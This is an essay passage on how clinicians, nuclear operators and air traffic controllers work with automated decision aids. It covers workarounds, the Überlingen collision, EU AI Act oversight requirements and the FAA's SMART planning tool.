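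Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. They emailed the normal-looking ones in batches covering several weeks, and the answers took another week or two. If a picture looked wrong, some nurses used instant messaging, which usually brought a reply within days. Most nurses felt able to see that an eye was abnormal but couldn't say how severe the disease was. The software was meant to read the photograph and give a result while the patient was still there. Some nurses also hoped it would back them up with doctors who, in one nurse's words, "don't believe us."

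The developers had trained the software on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a certain standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press article, reports that the software rejected more than 20% of images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Nurses spent time retaking photographs or trying to edit them until the software accepted them. The images also had to be uploaded to a remote computer, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that people had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

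Refusing a bad photograph is sensible, since a guess could miss a disease that blinds people. But accuracy on the accepted images then doesn't describe what happens to every patient. Suppose that 100 patients each have one photograph taken, and the software rejects 20 and reads 90% of the rest correctly, which is roughly the accuracy its developers reported on good images. Then 72 patients go home with a correct result, 8 with a wrong one and 20 with none. The clinic's results depend as much on its lighting, and on whether a nurse has time to retake the photograph, as on the software's accuracy.

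Patients also did some of the work, taking a day off and travelling to another town when their images were rejected. This doesn't appear in any hospital's accounts, so a researcher who lists only employees would miss the people most burdened by the rejections.

### Recent reports from nurses

Newer tools do some things that these three didn't. *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* reports that nurses used generative AI, which produces text on request, to organise scattered data, improve messages to colleagues, write in other languages and summarise long papers. They said this saved them a good deal of typing and formatting. *Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice*, a systematic review, found 17 studies in which nurses said AI improved their work, for instance by helping them notice earlier that a patient was getting worse. Opinions were more mixed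 where the tool's benefits to the daily routine were unclear.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* describes a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, where in early 2025 the patient record gave nurses coloured risk scores with prompts to call for help, much as Duke's tablet had done. It also suggested text for their notes and reordered their task lists by estimated urgency, a function that had caused trouble for air traffic controllers. The hospital was still introducing the tools gradually, so nurses had AI prompts for some tasks and relied on their usual judgment for others. The study links nurses' intention to override alerts to fatigue from receiving too many. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 emergency nurses in China in late 2025 about using AI to decide which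 patients to see first. The nurses thought it could reduce work pressure but also had concerns.

So nurses still receive risk scores and still get tired of alerts, while some of their paperwork seems to have become quicker. This research depends on what nurses reported or intended, so it is harder to tell whether the reading, waiting and persuading that researchers saw at Duke has shrunk. For example, a nurse who saves ten minutes on a note may never learn that a colleague on the next shift spent five minutes checking it against the patient's results, and an interview with the first nurse would record only the saving.

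Field researchers studying a tool that writes notes should follow a note to its next reader. They could ask whether the nurse who signed the note first checked the draft against the record, and whether the reader can tell which sentences the nurse wrote. British doctors used to hint at things in their paper records, and London air traffic controllers could tell from the ink colour who had changed a flight strip. A fluent summary could lose both the hints and the signs of who wrote what, even if it contained no errors.

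### Whether the work goes away

Some of the extra work in these studies may have been temporary, because people were still learning to use a new tool. Some of the evidence from Duke supports this. At first, doctors didn't know who was calling and asked whether the calls had something to do with lawsuits, but those conversations became easier within months. Sendak and colleagues think that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early on and then corrected this with experience. The hospital also removed some of the work. After the interviews, nurses no longer had to call a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. For patients in treatment, they began phoning the bedside nurse directly instead of going through a charge nurse, who managed patient intake and was supposed to pass the message on.

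The radiology study is the best evidence on the other side. Urbanside had bought its breast and chest tools several years before the fieldwork, and the vendors had updated both repeatedly. The breast radiologists were still spending time on marks they didn't want, and the chest radiologists were still checking each circle. Both groups already knew how to use the software, but they still had the extra work because the tools produced unexplained results and the doctors were responsible for the diagnosis. Experience doesn't change that. The bone-age tool was new in 2018, so habits with it may have changed since.

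Some researchers go further and say the work never ends. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, reports Elish and Watkins's view that innovation will always need repair, and Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, call constant breakdown and repair an inherent feature of the digital environment. They are probably right that some repair always remains, since software changes, staff leave and new doctors have to learn who is phoning them. But a manager can't tell from a general claim about digital systems whether a hospital will need one hour of repair a week or a full-time nurse.

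Some of the extra work is useful. Faster connections in Thailand would remove the wait for uploads, and nothing of value would be lost. But if Duke removed the nurse who reads the record and decides how to present the case, doctors would again receive the warnings directly, which they had ignored before. The tool's developers had relied on the nurse's judgment to make a model with many false warnings usable, though such judgment can fail, as it did among the nursing students in the Ohio State experiment.

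Observers could settle the dispute about a particular tool fairly easily by timing the extra work for each output in the first month, after a year, and after a major update or a large change of staff. If the work is only part of adopting the tool, the time should fall and stay low. If the time rises again with each update, the hospital needs to budget for the work permanently.

### Following one output to the patient

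To trace the work, a researcher should pick outputs from the tool's log at random, including some that led to nothing, because staff asked for an example will usually remember a dramatic success or an annoying mistake. For each output, the researcher notes when it appeared and then observes whoever handles it next. At Duke this would take two observers, since the nurse monitored the emergency department remotely and the doctor was inside it. The researcher can also trace the work done before an output appears. Nurses had to verify the data before Sepsis Watch could use them, and in Thailand the most troublesome step was taking the photograph.

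The next step is to list everyone who handled the output, what they did, whether the plan mentioned it, and whether anyone had given them time for it. The table shows this for one red card at Duke. The last column is partly inference, so an observer would need to check it.

| Person | What they do with the card | In the plan? | Time for it | If they are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response nurse | Sees the card and phones the doctor | Yes | Shared with duties across the hospital | Nobody may call |
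| Rapid response nurse | Reads the full record and chooses when to call | No | None set aside | The doctor hears a risk level without the case behind it |
| Attending physician | Takes the call and decides | Yes | Between other patients | The decision can wait an hour or two |
| Attending physician | Tells the junior doctor and bedside nurse | Apparently overlooked | None set aside | Treatment may start late |
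| Bedside nurse | Gives the antibiotics | Yes | Part of existing work | The nurse upstairs has to chase the order |
| Developers | Watch for faults in the data | Yes | Part of their job | Scores may be wrong without anyone noticing |

"Time for it" is the column that managers are least likely to be able to fill in, but a simple estimate helps. If reading the record and making the call took ten minutes per patient (a made-up figure), 21 patients a day would take three and a half hours of a nurse's time. The hospital should then check the roster to see whether the nurse has enough quiet hours for this and, if not, which other duties would have to be reduced.

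Researchers can learn what happens when a person is absent by studying absences that occur anyway. The rapid response nurse will sometimes be at an emergency on another floor when a card turns red, and researchers can use the log to compare how long that card waited with how long cards waited on quieter days. They can also examine nights, holidays and the minutes around the handover of the tablet.

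One afternoon at Urbanside the chest tool stopped working. The radiologist messaged the technician, telephoned when he didn't reply, and read another patient's scan while she waited. Once she learned that the fault would last, she went back through the first scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report alone. This shows that the tool's result had become part of how she reached a diagnosis, though it doesn't show that she had lost any skill. The outage also made her work longer on the case, which a hospital would want to know before deciding how many radiologists to have on duty.

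## Telling a safe workaround from a dangerous one

Nurses at Duke read a patient's full record before phoning a doctor about a sepsis warning, although the design team hadn't asked them to. Someone at an American air traffic facility taped over an alert speaker. Both are workarounds, departures from the intended use of a tool or procedure to get the work done. Most people would approve of the first and condemn the second, but many cases are harder to judge, and the people who invent workarounds usually have a sensible reason.

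### Anaesthetists who fooled their monitor

In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) observed anaesthetists during 22 heart and chest operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine, as their hospital introduced a new computer system for monitoring patients. The system added mental and physical work, which tended to pile up when the anaesthetists were already busiest, a pattern known as "clumsy automation". The anaesthetists responded by changing how the system behaved ("system tailoring") and how they did their own work ("task tailoring").

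*The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, a 2002 report by O'Hara, Brown and colleagues for the American nuclear regulator, describes some of these adaptations. In one case, patient-monitoring software arranged the screen automatically, and the users didn't like the result. They found that adding fake input modules, which were monitoring channels with no data in them, moved the graphs of the patient's condition to where they wanted them. An anaesthetist could then look at the same spot for the same measurement throughout an operation. But a colleague who took over halfway through could mistake an empty channel for a failed sensor.

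The users also had to find their way through layers of menus. Doctors and technicians needed different things from the system, but both groups learned a few fixed routes and tended to get lost when they left them. Keeping to these routes left them more attention for the patient, but it also meant giving up functions that the hospital had paid for, some of which might have helped with an unusual complication. O'Hara and colleagues found that this is a general risk with computer displays. Very busy operators search less for information and may miss something important.

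Twenty-two operations are enough to document these habits, but far too few to show whether they made patients safer. Staff could at least set up the fake modules before the operation. Doing such work in a quiet period is another common way to cope with a demanding interface. It seems a good one because it moves the effort away from the moments when a mistake would matter most.

### Nuclear operators who finished the design

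Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns found that nuclear operators have more to do on a normal day than wait for an alarm, in a field study published in full in 2000. An earlier paper from the project, *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, reports that they observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. Roth explains in *'Finishing the Interface Design'* that both plants were in Canada. One had almost entirely hard-wired instruments, and the other was slightly more computerised.

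Operators at both plants altered the control room to make monitoring possible. They removed or reduced meaningless changes on the displays, made important information stand out, and created information the designers hadn't planned to provide. Roth calls this "finishing the design" and considers monitoring more like solving problems than keeping watch.

These adaptations differ greatly in risk. If an operator marks one meter among dozens so that everyone notices it, the worst likely result is that the mark stays after it is no longer useful. Stopping an alarm is riskier. O'Hara and colleagues mention operators who manipulated an automatic function to keep nuisance alarms from sounding. This lets the crew concentrate on meaningful alarms, but they may need the stopped alarm if conditions change, and someone has to remember to restore it, possibly on the next shift.

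At some plants with a mix of old and new equipment, operators also manipulated the control system to prevent automatic systems from starting when nobody wanted them to. They used approved procedures for an unplanned purpose, so checking whether they followed the rules would not have revealed the workaround.

Better computers don't seem to remove the need for such strategies. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes a follow-up study at a more automated plant, where researchers observed 11 operators for about 88 hours. The operators still took steps to keep their workload manageable, and they needed to know more about the interface than operators in older control rooms did.

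### The case for adaptation

Designers of nuclear plants have generally assumed that safety depends on limiting the variability of human behaviour through strict procedures, a rigid hierarchy and a fixed division of labour. Carvalho (2006) contrasts this assumption with the findings of field studies. An operator who uses a control room exactly as delivered, when its designers left it unfinished, has to deal with all the meaningless alarms as well as the real ones. On this view, workarounds help make an imperfect system safe, and a manager who eliminates them will make it more dangerous.

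People who hold this view also explain why workarounds have a bad reputation. *Perspectives on Human Error* criticises the usual response to accidents, which is to blame someone on the front line for undermining a system that otherwise worked as designed. Often the system had never quite worked as designed, and the same people had been making up for its faults every day. Investigators mostly hear about a workaround after it has failed, because nobody investigates the thousands of shifts on which it succeeded.

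A Paris controller told Mackay that working exactly to rule could cut traffic by half or more. Mackay concluded that even if this is only partly true, it is doubtful whether anyone should use technology to force controllers to obey abstract rules. But this is one controller's estimate of how much traffic the system can handle, and half the traffic, controlled strictly by the rules, might be safer. The claim is better evidence about responsibility than about safety. Managers who schedule today's traffic are relying on controllers to break rules, so they can't fairly treat rule-breaking as misconduct only when something goes wrong.

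Field studies by Sperandio, which O'Hara and colleagues summarise, are more relevant to safety. As controllers' workload rose, they gradually changed their methods and gave up less important aims, such as saving fuel, letting pilots fly at their preferred heights and giving passengers a smooth descent, but they continued to keep aircraft apart. Skilled controllers could handle more traffic than less skilled ones because they were better at changing their methods. If everyone had to use the full method at all times, control would therefore become unsafe at lower levels of traffic. This is probably the best argument for adaptation, though it depends on controllers knowing which aims they can safely give up.

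### The case against small departures

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that managers steadily press workers to save money, and that workers also want to save effort. Both pressures push working practices towards the point at which accidents happen. Nobody can see exactly where that point is, so workers may learn that they have reached it only when an accident happens.

Vaughan's research on the Challenger disaster explains how people can see warnings and not stop. On several shuttle flights before 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers analysed the damage each time and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". The engineers were behaving properly by their own organisation's standards and weren't knowingly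 taking wild risks.

A workaround can be sensible within one unit and still be dangerous when that unit suddenly has to work with others. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, a former army officer, argued that the units involved had each replaced some of the written rules with local habits that worked well from day to day, while assuming that everyone else still followed the rules. He called this "practical drift".

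Experience is a poor guide to whether a workaround is safe, as a made-up example shows. Suppose three independent safeguards each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed on any given night, and an accident happens only if all three fail. The chance of an accident is then one in a million per night. If people stop using one safeguard because it is a nuisance, the chance rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. They still have about a 90% chance of working 1,000 nights, or nearly three years, without an accident, so most such groups would sincerely report that the change had done no harm.

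This argument is too broad, because any organisation that has existed for a while has habits that differ from its written rules, and most of these habits never contribute to an accident. Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook explain how departures from the rules can become dangerous without anybody noticing, but a manager with 50 workarounds in one control room also needs to know which to worry about first.

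### The collision at Überlingen

Shortly before midnight on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for this part of German airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German federal accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the events almost second by second. Its times are two hours behind local time.

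Two controllers and two assistants were on the night shift in Zurich. Once traffic decreased, one controller normally went to rest in a lounge, out of calling distance, and came back early in the morning. This arrangement was unofficial, but controllers had followed it for many years, and managers knew about and tolerated it. That night the second controller left at about 21:15 and one of the assistants about ten minutes later. The remaining controller then had to do both controllers' jobs for the whole of Zurich's airspace, plus some of the supervisor's duties. The remaining assistant could help with routine tasks but wasn't qualified to control traffic.

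Technicians were also working on the computers that night to change the layout of the sectors. At 21:13 they switched the controller's workstation to a fallback mode. The radar still showed every aircraft, but it no longer labelled new ones automatically or displayed conflict alerts. The controller knew that fallback mode required him to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five. The loss of the visual alert wasn't mentioned in the written instructions or the briefing, and he didn't know about it.

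The technicians then asked to switch off the main telephone system. He refused at first because he needed it. A few minutes later the system manager, who was about to go off duty, asked again and told him the phones would be back in about 15 minutes and a backup was available. He agreed, but the backup did not work properly.

A delayed Airbus then appeared on its way to Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby. Neither controller had known it was coming when one of them went to rest. The remaining controller opened a second workstation next to the first to handle the approach, and rolled his chair between them. The second workstation used a different radio frequency and showed the radar picture at a different scale. He tried seven times to phone the airport.

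The Boeing had climbed to 36,000 feet with the controller's permission. The Tupolev's crew called him at the same height at 21:30:11, when the two aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart and heading for the same point at right angles. He didn't notice the conflict. The flight strips didn't show it either, because they listed no point that both aircraft would cross. Both aircraft also had permission to fly direct routes, so the printed routes no longer matched where they were going.

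At 21:33:24 a conflict alert went off at the Karlsruhe centre in Germany. Controllers there tried to phone Zurich eleven times. Nobody had told them that Zurich's main phone system was off. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency radio frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. The BFU thought a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably wouldn't have prevented the collision.

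The Zurich controller saw the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend at 21:34:49, a minute too late to keep the required separation. Both aircraft had TCAS, an onboard aid that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. Just as the controller finished speaking, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend while the Boeing also descended.

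The controller saw that the Tupolev had started descending, considered the problem solved, and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew radioed that they were making a "TCAS descent", but the Airbus crew was calling him at the same time and he didn't hear them. The Boeing and the Tupolev collided at 21:35:32.

A Eurocontrol analysis found that the first TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had obeyed them. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. The two safeguards failed together because their instructions conflicted and the controller had no automatic way of seeing what TCAS had told the pilots. BFU lists the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as an immediate cause, but it also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The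 Tupolev's flight manual gave controllers' instructions priority over TCAS, so the crew weren't clearly breaking a rule.

### Why the departures had looked harmless

| What people did | Why it looked harmless | What it took away |
|---|---|---|
| One controller went to rest | Traffic was light, and this had worked for years | The only colleague on shift who could spot the other's mistakes |
| Technicians put the radar in fallback mode | The work was planned, and every aircraft was still visible | A visual alert about two and a half minutes before the collision |
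| The controller released the phones | They would be off for 15 minutes, and there was a backup | A warning from Karlsruhe |
| Nobody told neighbouring centres about the phones | The manual required it but gave the job to no one in particular | Time for Karlsruhe to plan another way of reaching Zurich |
| Controllers gave both aircraft direct routes | This is routine and saves time | Flight strips that matched the actual routes |

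Several of these were within the rules. The technical work was official, and direct routes are part of normal control. On most nights, any one of them would have caused little trouble, because the other safeguards would still have been working. The made-up calculation above assumed that safeguards fail independently, but the same technical work had disabled both the visual alert and the main phones. Resting in shifts was much riskier that night than usual, and nobody had reconsidered it.

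The same controller had already let two aircraft come too close in May 2001, while he was working alone. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to his misjudging the separation he needed, a mistake made worse by the lack of a second controller. The company debriefed him for 30 minutes and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but controllers went on working alone at night. When the technicians switched his workstation to fallback mode in July 2002, the distance scale disappeared too.

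This supports the argument about drift, since an incident had pointed to the staffing but managers changed the screen. It doesn't support a simple rule against improvising, though, because the controller improvised sensibly in several ways that night. When the phone failed, for example, he asked an assistant to look for another number and eventually had the Airbus crew contact the airport themselves. The BFU found no reason to doubt his general competence and put much of the blame on management at his company, Skyguide. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it hadn't been running its controller training and safety management properly.

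### Questions to ask of a workaround

One test of a workaround is whether it adds or removes an independent check. Controllers in Paris and Zurich both had informal arrangements for getting through quiet shifts. In Paris, they sat next to each other at night so that nobody fell asleep, which kept a second qualified person at work. In Zurich, they took turns to leave the room, which removed that second person. A second person is a check only if they can recognise a mistake and feel free to mention it. The Zurich assistants said they avoided judging how controllers worked because some controllers considered it none of their business. Sperandio found that assistants become less useful as traffic increases, because they depend on instructions that the controller no longer has time to give.

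Keeping a workaround secret from colleagues and managers is a bad sign, but the Zurich managers knew about the resting arrangement and their knowledge protected nobody. The people who most need to know are those whose own plans depend on how the job is actually done, which in Zurich included whoever scheduled the technical work. A researcher can ask the technicians, the neighbouring units and the next shift to describe how the job is done. If they describe the official version, they are probably making plans that rely on it.

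One test of a workaround is whether it still works at peak load or when another part of the system fails. The Zurich controller had only three aircraft to deal with, but he was overloaded because two radio frequencies, two screens and a faulty phone all needed his attention at once. It helps to list everything the workaround relies on, then imagine each item missing and ask who would notice. A backup is much less useful if the person who needs help has to recognise the problem first. The Zurich arrangement relied on the controller to phone his colleague if he needed help, but he saw no reason to call because he didn't know about the conflict until it was too late.

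A workaround can be dangerous if it hides faults from the people who could fix them. Duke's developers learned from the nurses' paper template and improved their app. But if staff quietly compensate for a fault, the makers may never hear of it and may sell the same faulty product to the next hospital. Workarounds can also hide understaffing from managers. The Zurich controllers coped alone for years, which made an understaffed roster look adequate.

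The first question matters most. If a workaround removes a check, good answers to the other questions don't make up for it unless something else does the check's job. A bad answer to the last question is usually less urgent, and operators can often correct it by reporting the fault while they keep using the workaround. These questions come from a small number of cases, and nobody has tested whether workarounds that fail them lead to more accidents. The questions are most useful for deciding which workarounds to examine first.

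### Two workarounds compared

The anaesthetists' fake modules can be compared with a nuclear operator stopping a nuisance alarm. The sources describe both only briefly, so some of the answers below are expectations that an observer would need to check.

| Question | Fake input modules | Stopped nuisance alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | Probably none removed, since the real measurements stay on the screen | Removed for as long as the alarm is off |
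| Who knows | The regular users, but perhaps not a relief | Depends on whether the crew records it |
| Peak load or another failure | Helps at peak load, but could confuse someone looking for a failed sensor | Helps at peak load, but dangerous if the condition becomes real |
| Faults hidden | Yes, the makers may think the automatic layout works | Yes, if nobody reports that the alarm is wrong |

The fake modules look fairly safe. They rearrange information without removing any, and staff can set them up before the patient arrives. The hospital could deal with the main danger by labelling the empty channels and having anaesthetists mention them at each handover. It should also tell the manufacturer, because a setting that let users choose the layout would make the fake modules unnecessary. Banning them without providing such a setting would force anaesthetists to search for information during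 surgery.

Whether it is safe to stop an alarm depends on how the crew does it. Suppose a low-pressure alarm keeps sounding because maintenance staff have drained the pipe. If the operator stops the alarm, logs this, tells the next crew and restores it when the pipe is full again, very little is lost, because the alarm gives no useful information while the pipe is empty. Similarly, little is lost when a controller dismisses a false conflict alert after checking the two aircraft.

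Now suppose the pipe is in use and the alarm sounds every few hours because its limit is slightly too sensitive. The operator turns it off, the next crew leaves it off, and after a month nobody remembers that it used to sound. The operators may have been right every time they judged the alarm false, but now no alarm will sound if the pipe leaks. The crew should turn it back on and ask an engineer to correct the limit. Until then, someone could read the pressure at fixed times, preferably from a different instrument, so that one faulty sensor can't affect both the alarm and the manual check.

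## Judging whether an operator really oversees the aid

When the FAA launched an AI planning tool around Washington in September 2026, it said that air traffic controllers would keep complete authority over every final choice, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). That authority doesn't ensure that a controller would notice a bad recommendation and be able to act on it in time. The nursing students in the Ohio State experiment were free to reject the algorithm's predictions, but they still followed wrong ones. To find out whether someone really oversees a tool, researchers have to look at the working conditions as well as the rules.

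### What the rules require

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, spot signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

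Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on a system's output, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier objected in 2025 that this puts most of the duty on providers and does too little about the design and the workplace, which also cause the bias. The field studies support their objection. The breast and chest radiologists at Urbanside probably knew equally well that software can mislead, but the chest radiologists had more time and a scan they could search again.

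Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval. The postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so a hospital should check which timetable applies to its tool.

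Air traffic control isn't on the list, and the article applies to it only indirectly. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules about AI in safety components, including those used in air traffic management. A European control centre therefore won't know exactly what oversight means for its tools until those rules are written.

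Much of the detail will come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1, the AI assists someone, for example by suggesting an action. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions under supervision. Level 3 is for systems that act more independently. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for Levels 1 and 2 and asked the industry for comments. The levels are useful because they separate jobs that look alike from outside. For example, a controller who accepts suggestions may have the same desk and job title as one who can veto an action already under way.

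Philip Smith, Emilie Roth and colleagues wrote guidance in 2025 on the human factors of bringing AI and machine learning into FAA systems. Procter and Rouncefield cite it among several warnings that controllers could lose skill if they only supervise the automation. Guidance can improve a design if developers use it early enough, but it doesn't give a controller the time or the right to refuse a recommendation.

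### Green's objection, and a reply

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some kind of human oversight, and he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. In the research he reviews, people often can't tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and they frequently make the result worse when they override it.

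If that is true, Green continues, an oversight rule fails to help and also gives an agency a reason to adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. Officials can answer any objection by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When the tool goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the people who bought or built it. Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the researchers who studied Sepsis Watch at Duke, had earlier called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

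Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, and to submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. He doesn't want the algorithm to make decisions without a person involved.

One reply is that his evidence comes largely from settings such as courts and welfare offices, where people predict what a stranger will do and may never learn whether they were right. Air traffic controllers are in a better position because they soon see on radar what happens to aircraft they leave alone, and in the FAA's recordings they had usually acted before the conflict alert appeared. So it would be wrong to conclude that nobody can oversee an algorithm.

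In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles a person can play in an automated system, including correcting its errors, taking over when it fails, slowing it down, and being someone to hold accountable. Lawmakers often require a person without specifying the role, and someone who is there to be accountable may be badly placed to correct errors. On this view, the fault lies in vague rules and badly designed jobs, which legislators and designers can improve.

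These replies limit Green's first claim but do not refute his main proposal. If some people can oversee some tools under some conditions, anyone who claims that a person is in charge should have to show that those conditions exist. At present, a statement in a press release is usually enough.

### Six conditions for real oversight

The field studies suggest six conditions for real oversight. Each comes from at least one case in which its presence helped or its absence caused trouble. Nobody has tested whether the six together are enough, and their importance varies with the tool.

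| Condition | Field finding behind it | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | The controller at Überlingen saw the conflict too late | Time the gap between an output and the last moment when refusing it would help, in the busiest hour |
| A second source of information | Bone-age radiologists could only look at the same X-ray again | Note what operators look at or whom they ask before they decide |
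| Knowledge of where the aid fails | UK controllers describe their tools' trust contours | Have operators list the failures they expect, then compare the list with the logs |
| Practised skill | Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade without use | Have operators do the job without the aid in a simulator, before it arrives and at intervals afterwards |
| Authority to refuse | An American controller had to pass on altitude alerts that the controller knew were false | Follow refusals and find out what they cost the person who refused |
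| Colleagues who notice | URET let one controller run a sector alone for longer | Record who could see or hear each decision, and how often they questioned it |

The first condition can be checked partly with arithmetic. Suppose an AI system proposes 60 instructions an hour and a controller needs 40 seconds to check each one (both figures are made up). Checking them all takes 40 minutes an hour, which is possible but leaves little time for other work. If traffic doubles, checking would take 80 minutes an hour, so the controller has to let some instructions through unread. A trial in moderate traffic would not reveal this.

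A second source helps an operator check an aid only if it can be right when the aid is wrong. When a nurse checks a risk score against an automatic summary, both may come from the same faulty record. The observer should therefore trace where each source gets its data. The most independent check is often the simplest, such as looking at the patient or asking the pilot.

Authority to refuse the aid is the easiest condition to write into a procedure but probably the hardest to observe, because people who expect trouble from refusing may never try it. Observers can compare how much effort it takes to accept and to refuse. If an operator can accept with one click but has to type a reason to refuse, the design favours acceptance. Observers can also ask what happened the last time someone refused and turned out to be wrong. If nobody can remember a refusal, either the aid has been very good or people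 don't feel free to refuse it.

Managers often cite an operator's refusal rate as proof of oversight, but the rate alone is weak evidence. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. An operator who refuses ten of the bad ones catches half of the tool's errors, while an operator who refuses ten recommendations at random catches an average of 0.2 errors. Both have a refusal rate of 1%. To tell them apart, someone has to judge a sample of recommendations independently, including accepted ones, without knowing what the operator did.

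Strength on one condition can't always make up for weakness on another. An operator with full authority but no time can only accept the aid's output. Plenty of time is little help to an operator who doesn't know where the aid goes wrong and has nothing to compare its output with.

### An AI planning tool in American airspace

The FAA's new tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), recommends changes to schedules and routes so that traffic doesn't exceed what a piece of airspace or an airport can handle. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, describes how it works. The software draws on 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and the number of controllers on duty. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia,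 which passes them to the facilities that handle the relevant airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act on them.

Controllers still separate the aircraft. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning tool that works alongside the existing systems and gives everyone the same information before flights depart. This makes it more like the scheduling aid that NASA and the FAA tested in Denver than a conflict alert.

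Officials have given different answers about how far ahead the aid works. In FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the announcement of the contract, the agency said the aid would identify delays and spare airspace days, weeks or even months ahead. According to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a controller would get a notice an hour and a half to two hours before a conflict, compared with 15 minutes now. They may have been describing different functions. Somebody overseeing a change to a flight due in two hours has far less time to consult others than somebody overseeing a change to next month's schedule.

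It is also unclear who can refuse the aid's advice. Pope writes that local managers decide. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives that choice to local controllers, and the FAA's assurance was also about controllers. If a manager accepts a new route, the controller presumably receives the aircraft on that route and has to handle it. The controller then keeps authority over separation but not necessarily over the plan that brought the traffic there. A bad plan would probably overload a sector before it endangered any particular pair of aircraft, and controllers would absorb the extra work.

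Of the six conditions, SMART best meets the one about time. A manager with an hour or more can phone a neighbouring facility, check the weather and ask the controllers how they are coping. Local staff may know things that the 200 data streams leave out, such as a trainee at one of the positions, which gives them a second source of information if they have time to use it.

Their knowledge of where the tool fails is much more doubtful. In October 2026, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote to the FAA asking it to pause the tool (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They complained that they had seen no reports of safety testing. They had also heard from several sources that frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all, and had no time to learn how the system worked. This account is second-hand, and the lawmakers don't name their sources. They asked for an answer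 by 19 October (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). The FAA's update of 10 November announced that the tool would cover the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, but didn't address the questions about testing and training. Two weeks later, House Democrats were again asking about testing, training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

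Even well-trained managers would have had little chance to learn from experience. The FAA said on 10 November that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day since the launch on 21 September. With several shifts sharing those flights, any one manager would have seen only a handful, and a manager may never find out what would have happened on the original route.

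The figures are evidence that the tool can save time and fuel, but they don't show whether people oversee it. The FAA didn't say how many recommendations the tool had made, how many the specialists in Washington had stopped, or how many local managers had refused. If the tool made 180 recommendations and people accepted every one, the advice could have been excellent, or people could have accepted it without really checking. If it made 1,000, people rejected most of them, and it would be important to know why.

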